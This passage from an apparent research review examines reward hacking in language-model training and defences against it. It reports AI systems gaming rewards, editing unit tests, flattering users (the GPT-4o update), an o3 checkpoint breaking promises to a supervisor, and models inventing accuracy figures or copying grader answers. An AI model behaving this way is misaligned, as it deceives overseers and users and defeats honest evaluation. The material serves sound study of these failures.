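Gao and colleagues' result is compatible with these results, because a larger reward model may make fewer errors on the responses that a policy is likely to write and still make many that a direct search can find. Their experiment also isolated the effect of size, which comparisons among published models cannot do.

### Whether training reaches the same errors

Training won't necessarily find an error that an attacker can find, because a policy, unlike an attacker, has to reach it from fluent text, often under a KL penalty.

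The difficulty depends on how unlikely the text is. Li and colleagues report this as perplexity, which is 10 if a language model gives each token a probability of one in ten on average. Their strings have up to seven tokens and perplexities of 1 to 100, compared with a million or more for strings from older, gradient-based attacks.

A policy that starts with the same probabilities would write a given seven-token string of perplexity 10 once in ten million attempts. To produce it every time, the policy would need a KL divergence of about 16 nats. For a seven-token string with a perplexity of a million, the probability is one in 10⁴² and the divergence is about 97 nats. Suppose an accepted answer receives 1 point and the penalty is 0.05 points per nat. The total penalty would be 0.8 points for the first string and 4.8 points for the second, so only the first would be worth using.

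The policy also has to discover the string. One of Li and colleagues' training runs samples 8,000 responses, so a string with a one in ten million chance of appearing in each response has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing during the run. Training can still reach the string in stages if partial versions of it earn more reward than ordinary text. A reward model that gives graded scores can more easily reward these partial versions than a judge that only answers yes or no.

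Adv-RM's attacker started as an ordinary chat model and ended up writing gibberish that a leading reward model scored highly. Reinforcement learning can therefore reach such errors even when it starts from fluent text. However, the attacker was also rewarded for responses that a second reward model scored low. Policies trained on the target's score alone had failure rates of 18% to 24%, compared with 79% to 100% for the attacker. In the synthetic setting, where the gold model could be used to check quality, only about 1% of these policies' responses met the strict standard for a successful attack. Many of the others were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

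Training sometimes exposes a reward model's error before anyone searches for it. Zhao and colleagues began their study because one of their own training runs had collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, its KL divergence surged, and it wrote little except openings such as "Solution", which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct. The researchers then tested these openings on other judges. When a search finds short, common phrases like these, a policy could easily find them during training too.

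Li and colleagues used mathematics problems to compare errors found by search with errors that arose in training, testing the same judges for both. The table shows how often their strings fooled each judge when submitted in place of the whole response, and what happened when a policy trained on that judge's verdicts. A training run counts as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

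| Judge | Questions on which searched strings worked | Training runs that collapsed | What the policy mostly wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 | Empty responses |
| Omni-Judge | 99% | None | No exploit found |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 | Unfinished solutions with no answer |

The search predicted poorly which judge would fail. Against Omni-Judge, it succeeded mostly with strings that contain special formatting markers, which a policy rarely writes. Removing those strings lowered Omni-Judge's false positive rate on a separate test from 30% to 1%, but lowered Qwen3-30B's only from 98% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fooled Qwen3-30B. This probably explains why a small 0.5-billion-parameter policy found errors in Qwen3-30B but not in Omni-Judge.

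General-Verifier failed in a way that the search had not covered. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge generated one itself and accepted the solution. Its 0% rate may also reflect how Li and colleagues ran the test. They also report 0% for the ten empty responses from the earlier study, but Zhao and colleagues found that this judge accepted a blank space on 67% of questions from the same benchmark. The two groups probably gave it different instructions.

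Even for Qwen3-30B, where both methods succeeded, they mostly found different errors. Over 20 runs on two sets of problems, the judge accepted 13,190 wrong responses, of which 88% were empty and only about 2% resembled the strings the search had found. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' claim that the policies converged on the kind of exploit their search had discovered.

The strings found by the search still helped repair the judge. After Li and colleagues retrained the judge on them, none of ten new runs on the mathematics problems collapsed, and the judge accepted an average of 42 wrong responses per run, down from 655. Across both sets of problems, it accepted 74 empty responses, down from 11,594, although the strings had not included an empty response.

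The policy's ability also mattered. Wang and colleagues expect gaming to escalate as policies become more capable, from surface features such as length to deliberate manipulation of the judge. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-30B accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong responses, all below the threshold for collapse. The larger policy could solve more of the problems, so giving an empty response would raise its reward by less. Three runs are too few to show whether it would have found a subtler exploit on problems it could not solve.

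## Attempts to keep the reward model accurate during training

In three Atari games, new agents gamed the reward model once it stopped receiving labels, which suggests that online feedback had kept the original agents from doing so. That test used only one frozen reward model per game. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, where they can control how many labels the reward model receives and which responses are labeled. They have also tried cheaper ways to stop a policy from exploiting its reward model.

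### Relabelling in rounds

Developers of language models usually collect online feedback in rounds, a procedure called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF). In each round, annotators compare pairs of responses from the latest policy. The developers train a reward model on these comparisons, then freeze it until the next round while they train the policy against it. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites the deployed Claude and Llama models as evidence that the method works.

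*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how iterated RLHF affects overoptimisation. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced the annotators and supplied 1,000 comparisons per round. The researchers ran four rounds, each with 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning under a very weak KL penalty, and repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

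In the first round, the gold reward fell steeply once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended below zero. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. The gains shrank after the third round, and every method still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

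By the fourth round, that reward model had four times as many labels as the first one, so the improvement could have come from the extra labels. They can't be the whole explanation, because a second version of the experiment also avoided the collapse without them. In that version, the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, and the policy started from the same point as in the first round. The policy scored lower than in the version with all the labels, but the difference from the first round probably comes from which responses the labels covered. This version had only four seeds, but it is better evidence for the online-feedback explanation than the Atari test because the amount of training and the number of labels stayed the same.

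These successful runs reset the policy to its original state at the start of every round. When the policy continued from where the previous round ended, it did not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's start and end gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

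The Atari agents kept training without such resets. They may have avoided lasting damage because Ibarz and colleagues updated the reward model after each of 500 short rounds, which left the agents little time to exploit any one version. Wolf and colleagues updated their reward model only between four long rounds.

Iterated relabelling therefore delays gaming, and resetting the policy limits the harm from any gaming that has already occurred. Neither removes it.

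Old labels remain useful alongside new ones. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which updates the policy and the reward model in turn, got a better policy from a mixture of old and new comparisons than from either alone. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), developers of a production chat system retrained its reward models as new batches of labels arrived. Between the September and December 2024 versions, accuracy on all the data rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for one type of conversation data and from 57.3% to 65.0% for another. Adding a batch improved accuracy on that batch but did little for earlier ones. New labels seem to correct a reward model mainly on behaviour similar to what they cover, so they are enough only if developers keep collecting them as the policy changes.

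### When fresh labels leave the error in place

A comparison records which response is better but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* how this can defeat relabelling. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to link an irrelevant word, "AI", to quality. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the policy's responses were good and used the word, while the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1, the annotator, preferred the version without the word in 79% of otherwise similar pairs. But in 41% of the training pairs, the preferred response contained the word and the rejected one did not, compared with 0.1% for the reverse. The reward model learned to reward the word, and reinforcement learning raised the share of responses containing it from 19% to 100%.

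The researchers then ran five rounds of relabelling, restarting the policy each time. Use of the word spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but the responses also improved more slowly in the fifth.

The correction came late because almost every response from the best policy now contained the word. When both responses in a pair share a fault, comparing them gives no information about it, so the new pairs only diluted the old ones. If a fault appears in a fraction p of responses, a random pair contains one faulty and one sound response with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 but only about 2% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Annotators who compare the current policy's responses only with each other can therefore miss a nearly universal exploit as easily as a rare one. Comparing current responses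 with older ones would help.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates such links. In what they call "alignment tampering", the policy influences the labels only by writing responses, so it is not reward tampering in the usual sense.

Retraining can also fail because the reward model is too simple. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulated a policy that chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space, where the true reward has a single sharp peak. They kept retraining a small reward network on the 50 most recent examples, labeled with their true rewards. The policy at first approached the peak, then drifted away. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network could improve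 the result substantially. A small network presumably loses accuracy in one region as it gains accuracy in another, so the policy can keep finding new errors.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, accounts for the next update to the reward model when training the policy. It penalises any response that the reward model overrates. The penalty grows with the size of the error and with how strongly training on the response would change its score. Calculating the penalty requires the true reward, so they also tested a substitute that compares the last two versions of the reward model. In the simplest form of this substitute, a response that scored 5 under the previous version and 3 under the current one receives a penalty proportional to the drop of 2.

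They tested both penalties on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Excluding ties, a separate model preferred the penalized model's responses to those from ordinary iterated RLHF in 63% of comparisons when the penalty used the true preferences, and in 55% when it used the substitute. The 55% result is weak, because 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties and the one-sided p-value was 0.03. The method may reduce the harm from gaming, but the version engineers could use in practice has shown only a small benefit.

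A cheaper approach is to reuse the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimisation as a mismatch between the responses in the reward model's training data and those the policy now writes. The paper reports that correcting the reward model for this mismatch several times during training, without new labels, led to a higher final reward than standard training, which stagnated early. The correction can delay gaming by making the reward model more accurate where old and new responses overlap, but it cannot show how good a kind of response is when no label covers it.

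### Ensembles that penalise disagreement

If several reward models have different errors, their disagreement can warn of a false score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, then compared three ways to combine the scores. The first takes the average. The second, worst-case optimisation, takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

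reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose the five models give a bad response scores of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all give a sound response a score of 3. Averaging gives the bad response 3.4 and ranks it first. Taking the lowest score gives it 2, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives it about −0.5, so both methods rank the sound response first. If all five models gave the bad response a 9, all three methods would rank it first.

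The experiment used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion, and 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats), averaging showed overoptimisation, but the worst-case and variance methods did not. Under reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented overoptimisation over the 3,000 training steps without a notable loss of performance.

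The wrong labels in this experiment were random, so no feature of a response made them more likely. In practice, though, reward models can all learn the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both types did better than a single reward model, but some gaming persisted even with separate pretraining, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles therefore prevent some gaming and delay some, but they cannot detect errors that all their members share.

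Later work mainly reduces the computation needed to run several large models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that share most of one network between several output layers, or average the weights of several reward models into one. Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. At 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or weights did not clearly improve on using the latest reward model alone. At 160 million parameters, the average and worst-case scores improved substantially and came close to the results from pooling all the labels.

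### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, but it limits how much the policy can gain from them. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy in theory weights each response's starting probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a loophole that scores 2 points above all the others. With λ = 1, the loophole's share rises to 0.7% and stays there however long training continues. With λ = 0.2, it rises to 96%. The penalty limits good behaviour equally, since an excellent response with the same starting probability and score as the loophole would also stop at 0.7% with λ = 1.

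Coste and colleagues found that, with a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation took a KL weight of 0.2, 20 times the weight that was enough with a cautious ensemble. The larger weight noticeably reduced the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues found that early stopping has a similar effect, but it requires engineers to know when to stop. They can't tell this from the reward model's own score, so they need an independent check, such as fresh human comparisons or a second reward model, although the second model may share the first one's errors. Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies recovered poorly, so stopping early matters more when the next round of training continues from the same policy.

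Both methods delay or limit gaming by giving up some optimisation.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a more selective method. They train a detector to recognise exploits, then reduce the reward only for responses it flags.

The first stage uses a frozen reward model and two other networks, the Hacker and the Auditor. The Hacker is a policy that learns to write responses that score highly and escape detection. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. Bukharin and colleagues' Adv-RM also trains an attacking policy, but uses its outputs to retrain the reward model.

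The Auditor needs examples of exploits, and some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. For each prompt, the method therefore compares the Hacker's response with a pair from the original labels, one preferred and one rejected. It calculates

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the score of the Hacker's response minus that of the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's response matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one, in activation space. Suspicion is G × (1 − C). If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 5, G is 3, so suspicion is 0.3 when C is 0.9 and 2.4 when C is 0.2. The Auditor trains on suspicious responses as examples of exploits and on preferred responses as examples of good behaviour. It also retrains on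 old exploits that it had trouble detecting, so that it does not forget them.

In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by Aᵞ, where A is the Auditor's estimate and γ sets the severity. On a test set of high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, these values leave 79% of the reward for a typical genuine response and 4% for a typical exploit. (This works as intended only for positive rewards, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number raises it.)

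The researchers tested three kinds of gaming. In the sycophancy test, the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the length test, it writes needlessly long summaries. In the code test, it can hard-code the expected outputs or alter the checks, and altering the checks is closer to tampering. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming | Problems solved on hidden tests |
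|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
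| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Auditing had the lowest rate of gaming in all three tests and kept nearly all the benefits of training. The other two models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, showed the same pattern. However, the ensemble in this comparison only averaged its scores, and Coste and colleagues had found averaging less effective than penalising disagreement. Even with auditing, the policy gamed the code task almost five times as often after training as before.

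An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length exploits detected the other kind reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC is the probability that the Auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, and 0.5 is chance. For transfer to or from the code task, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. A new kind of exploit may therefore need its own Auditor.

Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen in the second stage, so the policy is in effect training against a new frozen reward, the product of two networks, which may have errors of its own. The researchers expect the Auditor to remain effective because it trained against a policy that was trying to evade it. True performance did not collapse in their runs, but the policy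 could still find a weakness in longer ones. The evidence so far is that auditing greatly reduces the harm from gaming but does not eliminate it. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations and may not suit a reward model that changes during training, so it would be hard to combine with online feedback.

### The dispute over whether online feedback is enough

None of these defences makes a reward model reliable on every possible input. Most alignment proposals rely on helper models, such as reward models, to train or supervise a main system. Gleave and McLean argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, that many of these proposals will fail if the helpers remain exploitable. They point out that language models and superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable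 to adversarial attack.

Critics replied that a reward model only has to be accurate enough, on average, for the current policy's behaviour until the next update. It need not withstand every attack, because annotators can correct an error once the policy finds it, as Leike and colleagues argued in 2018. On this view, training with a fragile reward model simply requires more labels. The critics expected that number to fall, since larger models seemed to learn more from each label.

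Defenders of the essay accept the logic but doubt that the number of labels needed will stay manageable. A modest number may be enough if a label on one exploit also corrects many similar ones, but the number could grow exponentially if people have to label most exploits one by one. In other areas of machine learning, adversarial training with practical amounts of computation has made networks more robust but still vulnerable. Li and colleagues' retrained judge fits this pattern, since new strings could still fool it.

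The two sides also disagree about what harm reward gaming does. The critics think it mostly produces poor output, which companies have a commercial reason to fix early. The defenders worry that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could create a tendency that later training hides instead of removing. The coding model that quickly returned to its exploits after corrective training is some evidence for this, although its reward was programmed rather than learned.

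One proposal is to return to an earlier checkpoint whenever annotators find an exploit and retrain from there with the corrected reward model. This requires repeating the training done since that checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues' resets are a simple version of this method and gave the most robust results in their study.

The critics' position depends first on labels arriving fast enough. In the LeetCode experiment, exploits outnumbered correct solutions within about an hour and a half. If the reward had been learned, annotators would have had to find the exploit, label it and retrain the reward model within that time.

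The total number of labels matters too. The numbers in the following example are invented. The first agent receives 100 units of optimisation and needs 1,000 labels per unit to keep its reward model accurate. Each later agent receives ten times as much optimisation as the one before. The last three columns show how many labels each agent needs in total if the number per unit falls to a tenth, halves or doubles with each new agent.

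| Agent | Units of optimisation | Labels if the need per unit falls to a tenth | Labels if it halves | Labels if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 40 million |
| 4 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 12.5 million | 800 million |

One annotator producing 60 labels an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need less than one year to label enough data for the fourth agent in the first case, about 100 years in the second and nearly 6,700 in the third. Learning more from each label therefore keeps the annotation work down only if the number of labels needed per unit of optimisation falls as fast as the optimisation grows.

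The evidence is mixed on which case is realistic. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models withstood more optimisation with the same labels, which supports the critics. In Aouad and colleagues' simplified model, where the labels cover random responses, ten extra nats of useful optimisation require about 22,000 times as many comparisons. Relabelling after every nat could reduce this to ten batches of labels, provided that each batch brings as much progress as the last. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, equal batches brought smaller gains after the third round, though by then there was also less overoptimisation left to correct. Choosing better responses to label could reduce the number of labels needed, since *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* notes that standard methods label whatever varied responses the policy produces.

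The critics also assume that annotators recognise the fault, and they accept that annotators must therefore be hard to fool. Wolf and colleagues' experiment couldn't test that assumption, because their gold model's labels were correct by definition. If annotators consistently prefer a convincing wrong answer, faster relabelling teaches the reward model their mistake sooner.

Finally, the policy must do no irreversible harm before new labels correct the reward model. An Atari game restarts after a bad episode, and a developer can discard a bad summary. But if an agent deletes a customer's files or sends money to the wrong account during training, a later label can lower the reward for doing it again but can't undo the damage.

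## Reward gaming in large language-model training runs

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, simulated judges or loopholes that researchers had planted. Developers of commercial language models train on far more responses and a wider range of tasks, so gaming that depends on scale ought to show up in their runs. But those runs are harder to interpret because developers don't design them as controlled experiments.

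Wang and colleagues' survey compares three sources of reward for large language-model training runs: people's preferences, another language model's judgments, and a program. A reward model can learn from either of the first two, and both count as learned rewards. A reward learned from a language model inherits that model's biases. A programmed reward avoids those biases, but it usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. A single run can mix learned and programmed rewards.

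### How DeepSeek-R1 used reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model and described them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first, R1-Zero, was trained with only programmed rewards. A response earned reward for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses, roughly 100 times as many as in the LeetCode experiment. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

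DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to train R1-Zero because its researchers had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. They added that retraining the reward models would take substantial computing power and complicate the process. Leike and colleagues had proposed such retraining as a remedy in 2018, but the R1-Zero run does not show whether a regularly updated reward model would have resisted reward hacking for 10,400 steps.

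The second model, R1, also had to handle writing tasks and open questions, which a program can't grade. Its last stage of reinforcement learning therefore used programmed checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and made sure preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones. A separate safety reward model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

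This stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400. Its researchers found that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. If the batch size was unchanged, the last 400 steps produced about 205,000 responses, less than 4% of the number in R1-Zero's run. Programs scored some of these 205,000.

DeepSeek's account supports the argument from limited optimisation, because the company seems to have kept the learned reward usable by stopping early. It also suggests that a bigger reward model is not enough to prevent gaming. The helpfulness reward model has the same architecture as R1, which has 671 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the largest proxy that Gao and colleagues tested. However, DeepSeek's penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak. The KL weight in the earlier stages was 0.001,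 and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to limit how far the policy moved overall. A stronger penalty might have allowed a longer phase of training on the learned reward.

The peer-reviewed version of the work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives benchmark results from before and after this last stage.

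| Benchmark | What scores the answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | A language model | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | A language model | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | A program | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | A program | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The programmed measures did not fall, so the preference rewards did no visible harm to reasoning. The large gains on the two chat benchmarks are weaker evidence of better answers. DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the verdicts that trained its helpfulness model, so a policy that had only learned to produce answers that this kind of judge rates highly would also have scored well on that benchmark. Human comparisons of the two versions would be needed to tell whether the answers had improved.

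DeepSeek's researchers concluded that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses. They consider scaling up reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks with no reliable reward.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

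In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

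The added reward came from human judgements, so this is a case of learned reward. The users who gave the ratings approved of the wrong behaviour, as raters did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. A more accurate reward model or more ratings from the same users would therefore not have corrected it.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update.

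The case provides little evidence about scale. OpenAI attributed the problem to what it had rewarded and did not suggest that it had trained for too long.

### Rubrics and model judges

A newer form of learned reward uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the response names the symptoms that call for urgent care. A language model judges how well the response meets the criteria. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), this has become a standard way to train language models on tasks without verifiable answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, an earlier method that used one fixed set of principles for every task.

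The criteria are explicit, but a neural network decides whether a response meets them, so the reward has both kinds of weakness. The rubric may omit something important, and the judge may accept a response that fails a criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that developers often write the rubrics before training and leave them unchanged throughout. If the judge is also fixed, the two together are in effect a frozen reward model.

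*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the second weakness as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

The bias term covers the judge's preference for features such as length, flattery and claims that the response meets the criteria. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation increases the bias instead of the true reward. For example, if training lowers a response's true reward from 5.5 to 5 and raises its bias from 0.5 to 3, the score rises from 6 to 8 even though the response gets worse. Detecting this requires a second measure of quality.

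*Rubric Dropout* reports experiments that trained models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. At intervals during training, the training judge and a stronger "gold" judge graded the models' answers on benchmarks outside the training data. With enough training, the policy learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses. Gao and colleagues measured the same divergence, but here the judge grades against written criteria. Errors common to both judges could again go unnoticed.

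*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* recounts an earlier observation of such gaming. Models added long evaluations of their own work to their responses, which led the judge to wrongly mark criteria as met. The researchers who noticed this added criteria that penalised it, but this kind of fix requires someone to notice the trick first.

Rubric dropout aims to reduce reward gaming without identifying the trick. At each training step, the method removes a random part of each rubric from the reward, and dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked best. Responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If the responses differ on only one criterion, which some meet by a trick, a 40% dropout rate removes the trick's advantage in 40% of the steps. An honest improvement on that criterion would lose just as much. The method can therefore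 help only if real improvements tend to affect more criteria than tricks do, or if the changing reward makes a narrow trick harder to learn. The gold judge's scores improved, while the reward on the training tasks stayed close to that of ordinary training.

*RubricArmor* tries to repair the rubric before training begins by simulating how a policy might exploit it and revising the criteria to catch the faults this exposes. Direct searches for errors in reward models suggest a limit to this approach, since the exploits they find are often not the ones a policy finds during training.

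### Sensitivity to the grader during one o3 run

Checkpoints from one training run share a starting model and a training method, so they differ in fewer ways than two finished models do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured what they call reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They were not trying to catch the model exploiting a particular flaw.

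A reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards the right things, so reward-seeking is not itself gaming. But such a model would probably exploit any grader error it knew about, whether the grader was a learned reward model or a program. The exact mix of rewards in the o3 run is undisclosed, but the study describes the grader to the model as one that scores code, which suggests that programmed rewards played a large part.

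Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, that present those preferences as fact. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise this as a test and adjust its behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want.

For example, to measure a model's sensitivity to a preference about quotation marks in Python code, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint. One copy was trained on documents describing a grader that prefers single quotes and users who prefer double quotes, and the other on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then solved the same programming tasks. The grader and users had to disagree because, in early tests, models trained on documents about only one party's preference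 inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that switched to single quotes might then have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

If R₁ is the share of programs with single quotes from the first copy and R₂ is the share from the second, the measure is

gap = log [R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log [R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

Shares of 80% and 40% give a gap of 1.8. A positive gap means the grader's preference outweighed the users', and a gap of zero means neither outweighed the other. The logarithms make habits that start near 0% or 100% comparable with those that start near 50%.

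The study used three such choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that served as a control. Testing all six pairs of authorities, with each preference in both directions, required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in total. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and smaller or uncertain on the other two. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

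A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In its main task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

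| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little, as if it had already assumed this. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying, although the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The two checkpoints also differed in the same way on a test that tempts the model to falsify reports.

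Højmark and colleagues examined other explanations for the change, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better or remember them more often because they reason for longer, but found none adequate. They had also tried the method on three models they had each trained to please a known authority. It mostly identified the right authority, but in three of four evaluations it placed the model trained to please users slightly on the grader's side. The change from one checkpoint to the next is therefore more trustworthy than the size of a single gap.

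This is better evidence for an effect of continued training than any comparison between finished models, but it comes from one run and mostly short programming tasks. It also doesn't separate optimisation from capability, the two kinds of scale that matter most here. The late checkpoint had undergone more optimisation and was presumably more capable, and either difference could have made it more sensitive to the grader.

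Further tests showed that training on an exploitable reward can have a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming problems with unit tests that the models could edit. Both learned to edit the tests, which is tampering with a programmed reward. On a simple set of Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to tamper. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the training seems to have taught both models something broader than that trick, though to very different degrees.

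### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 finished models from four developers on the same tasks. Each model works in an isolated computer environment with a command line and Python, on jobs such as finding the cause of a fault in a large log or training a small predictive model. Every task can be solved honestly, but shortcuts are also available. For example, o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission, noticed that the script never loaded the trained model, then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

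The benchmark doesn't involve a learned reward. Programs check the results and scan the logs for exploits, some of which, such as editing a scoring script, are tampering. The benchmark therefore measures how readily a model exploits an evaluation after training, not whether it gamed the reward it was trained on.

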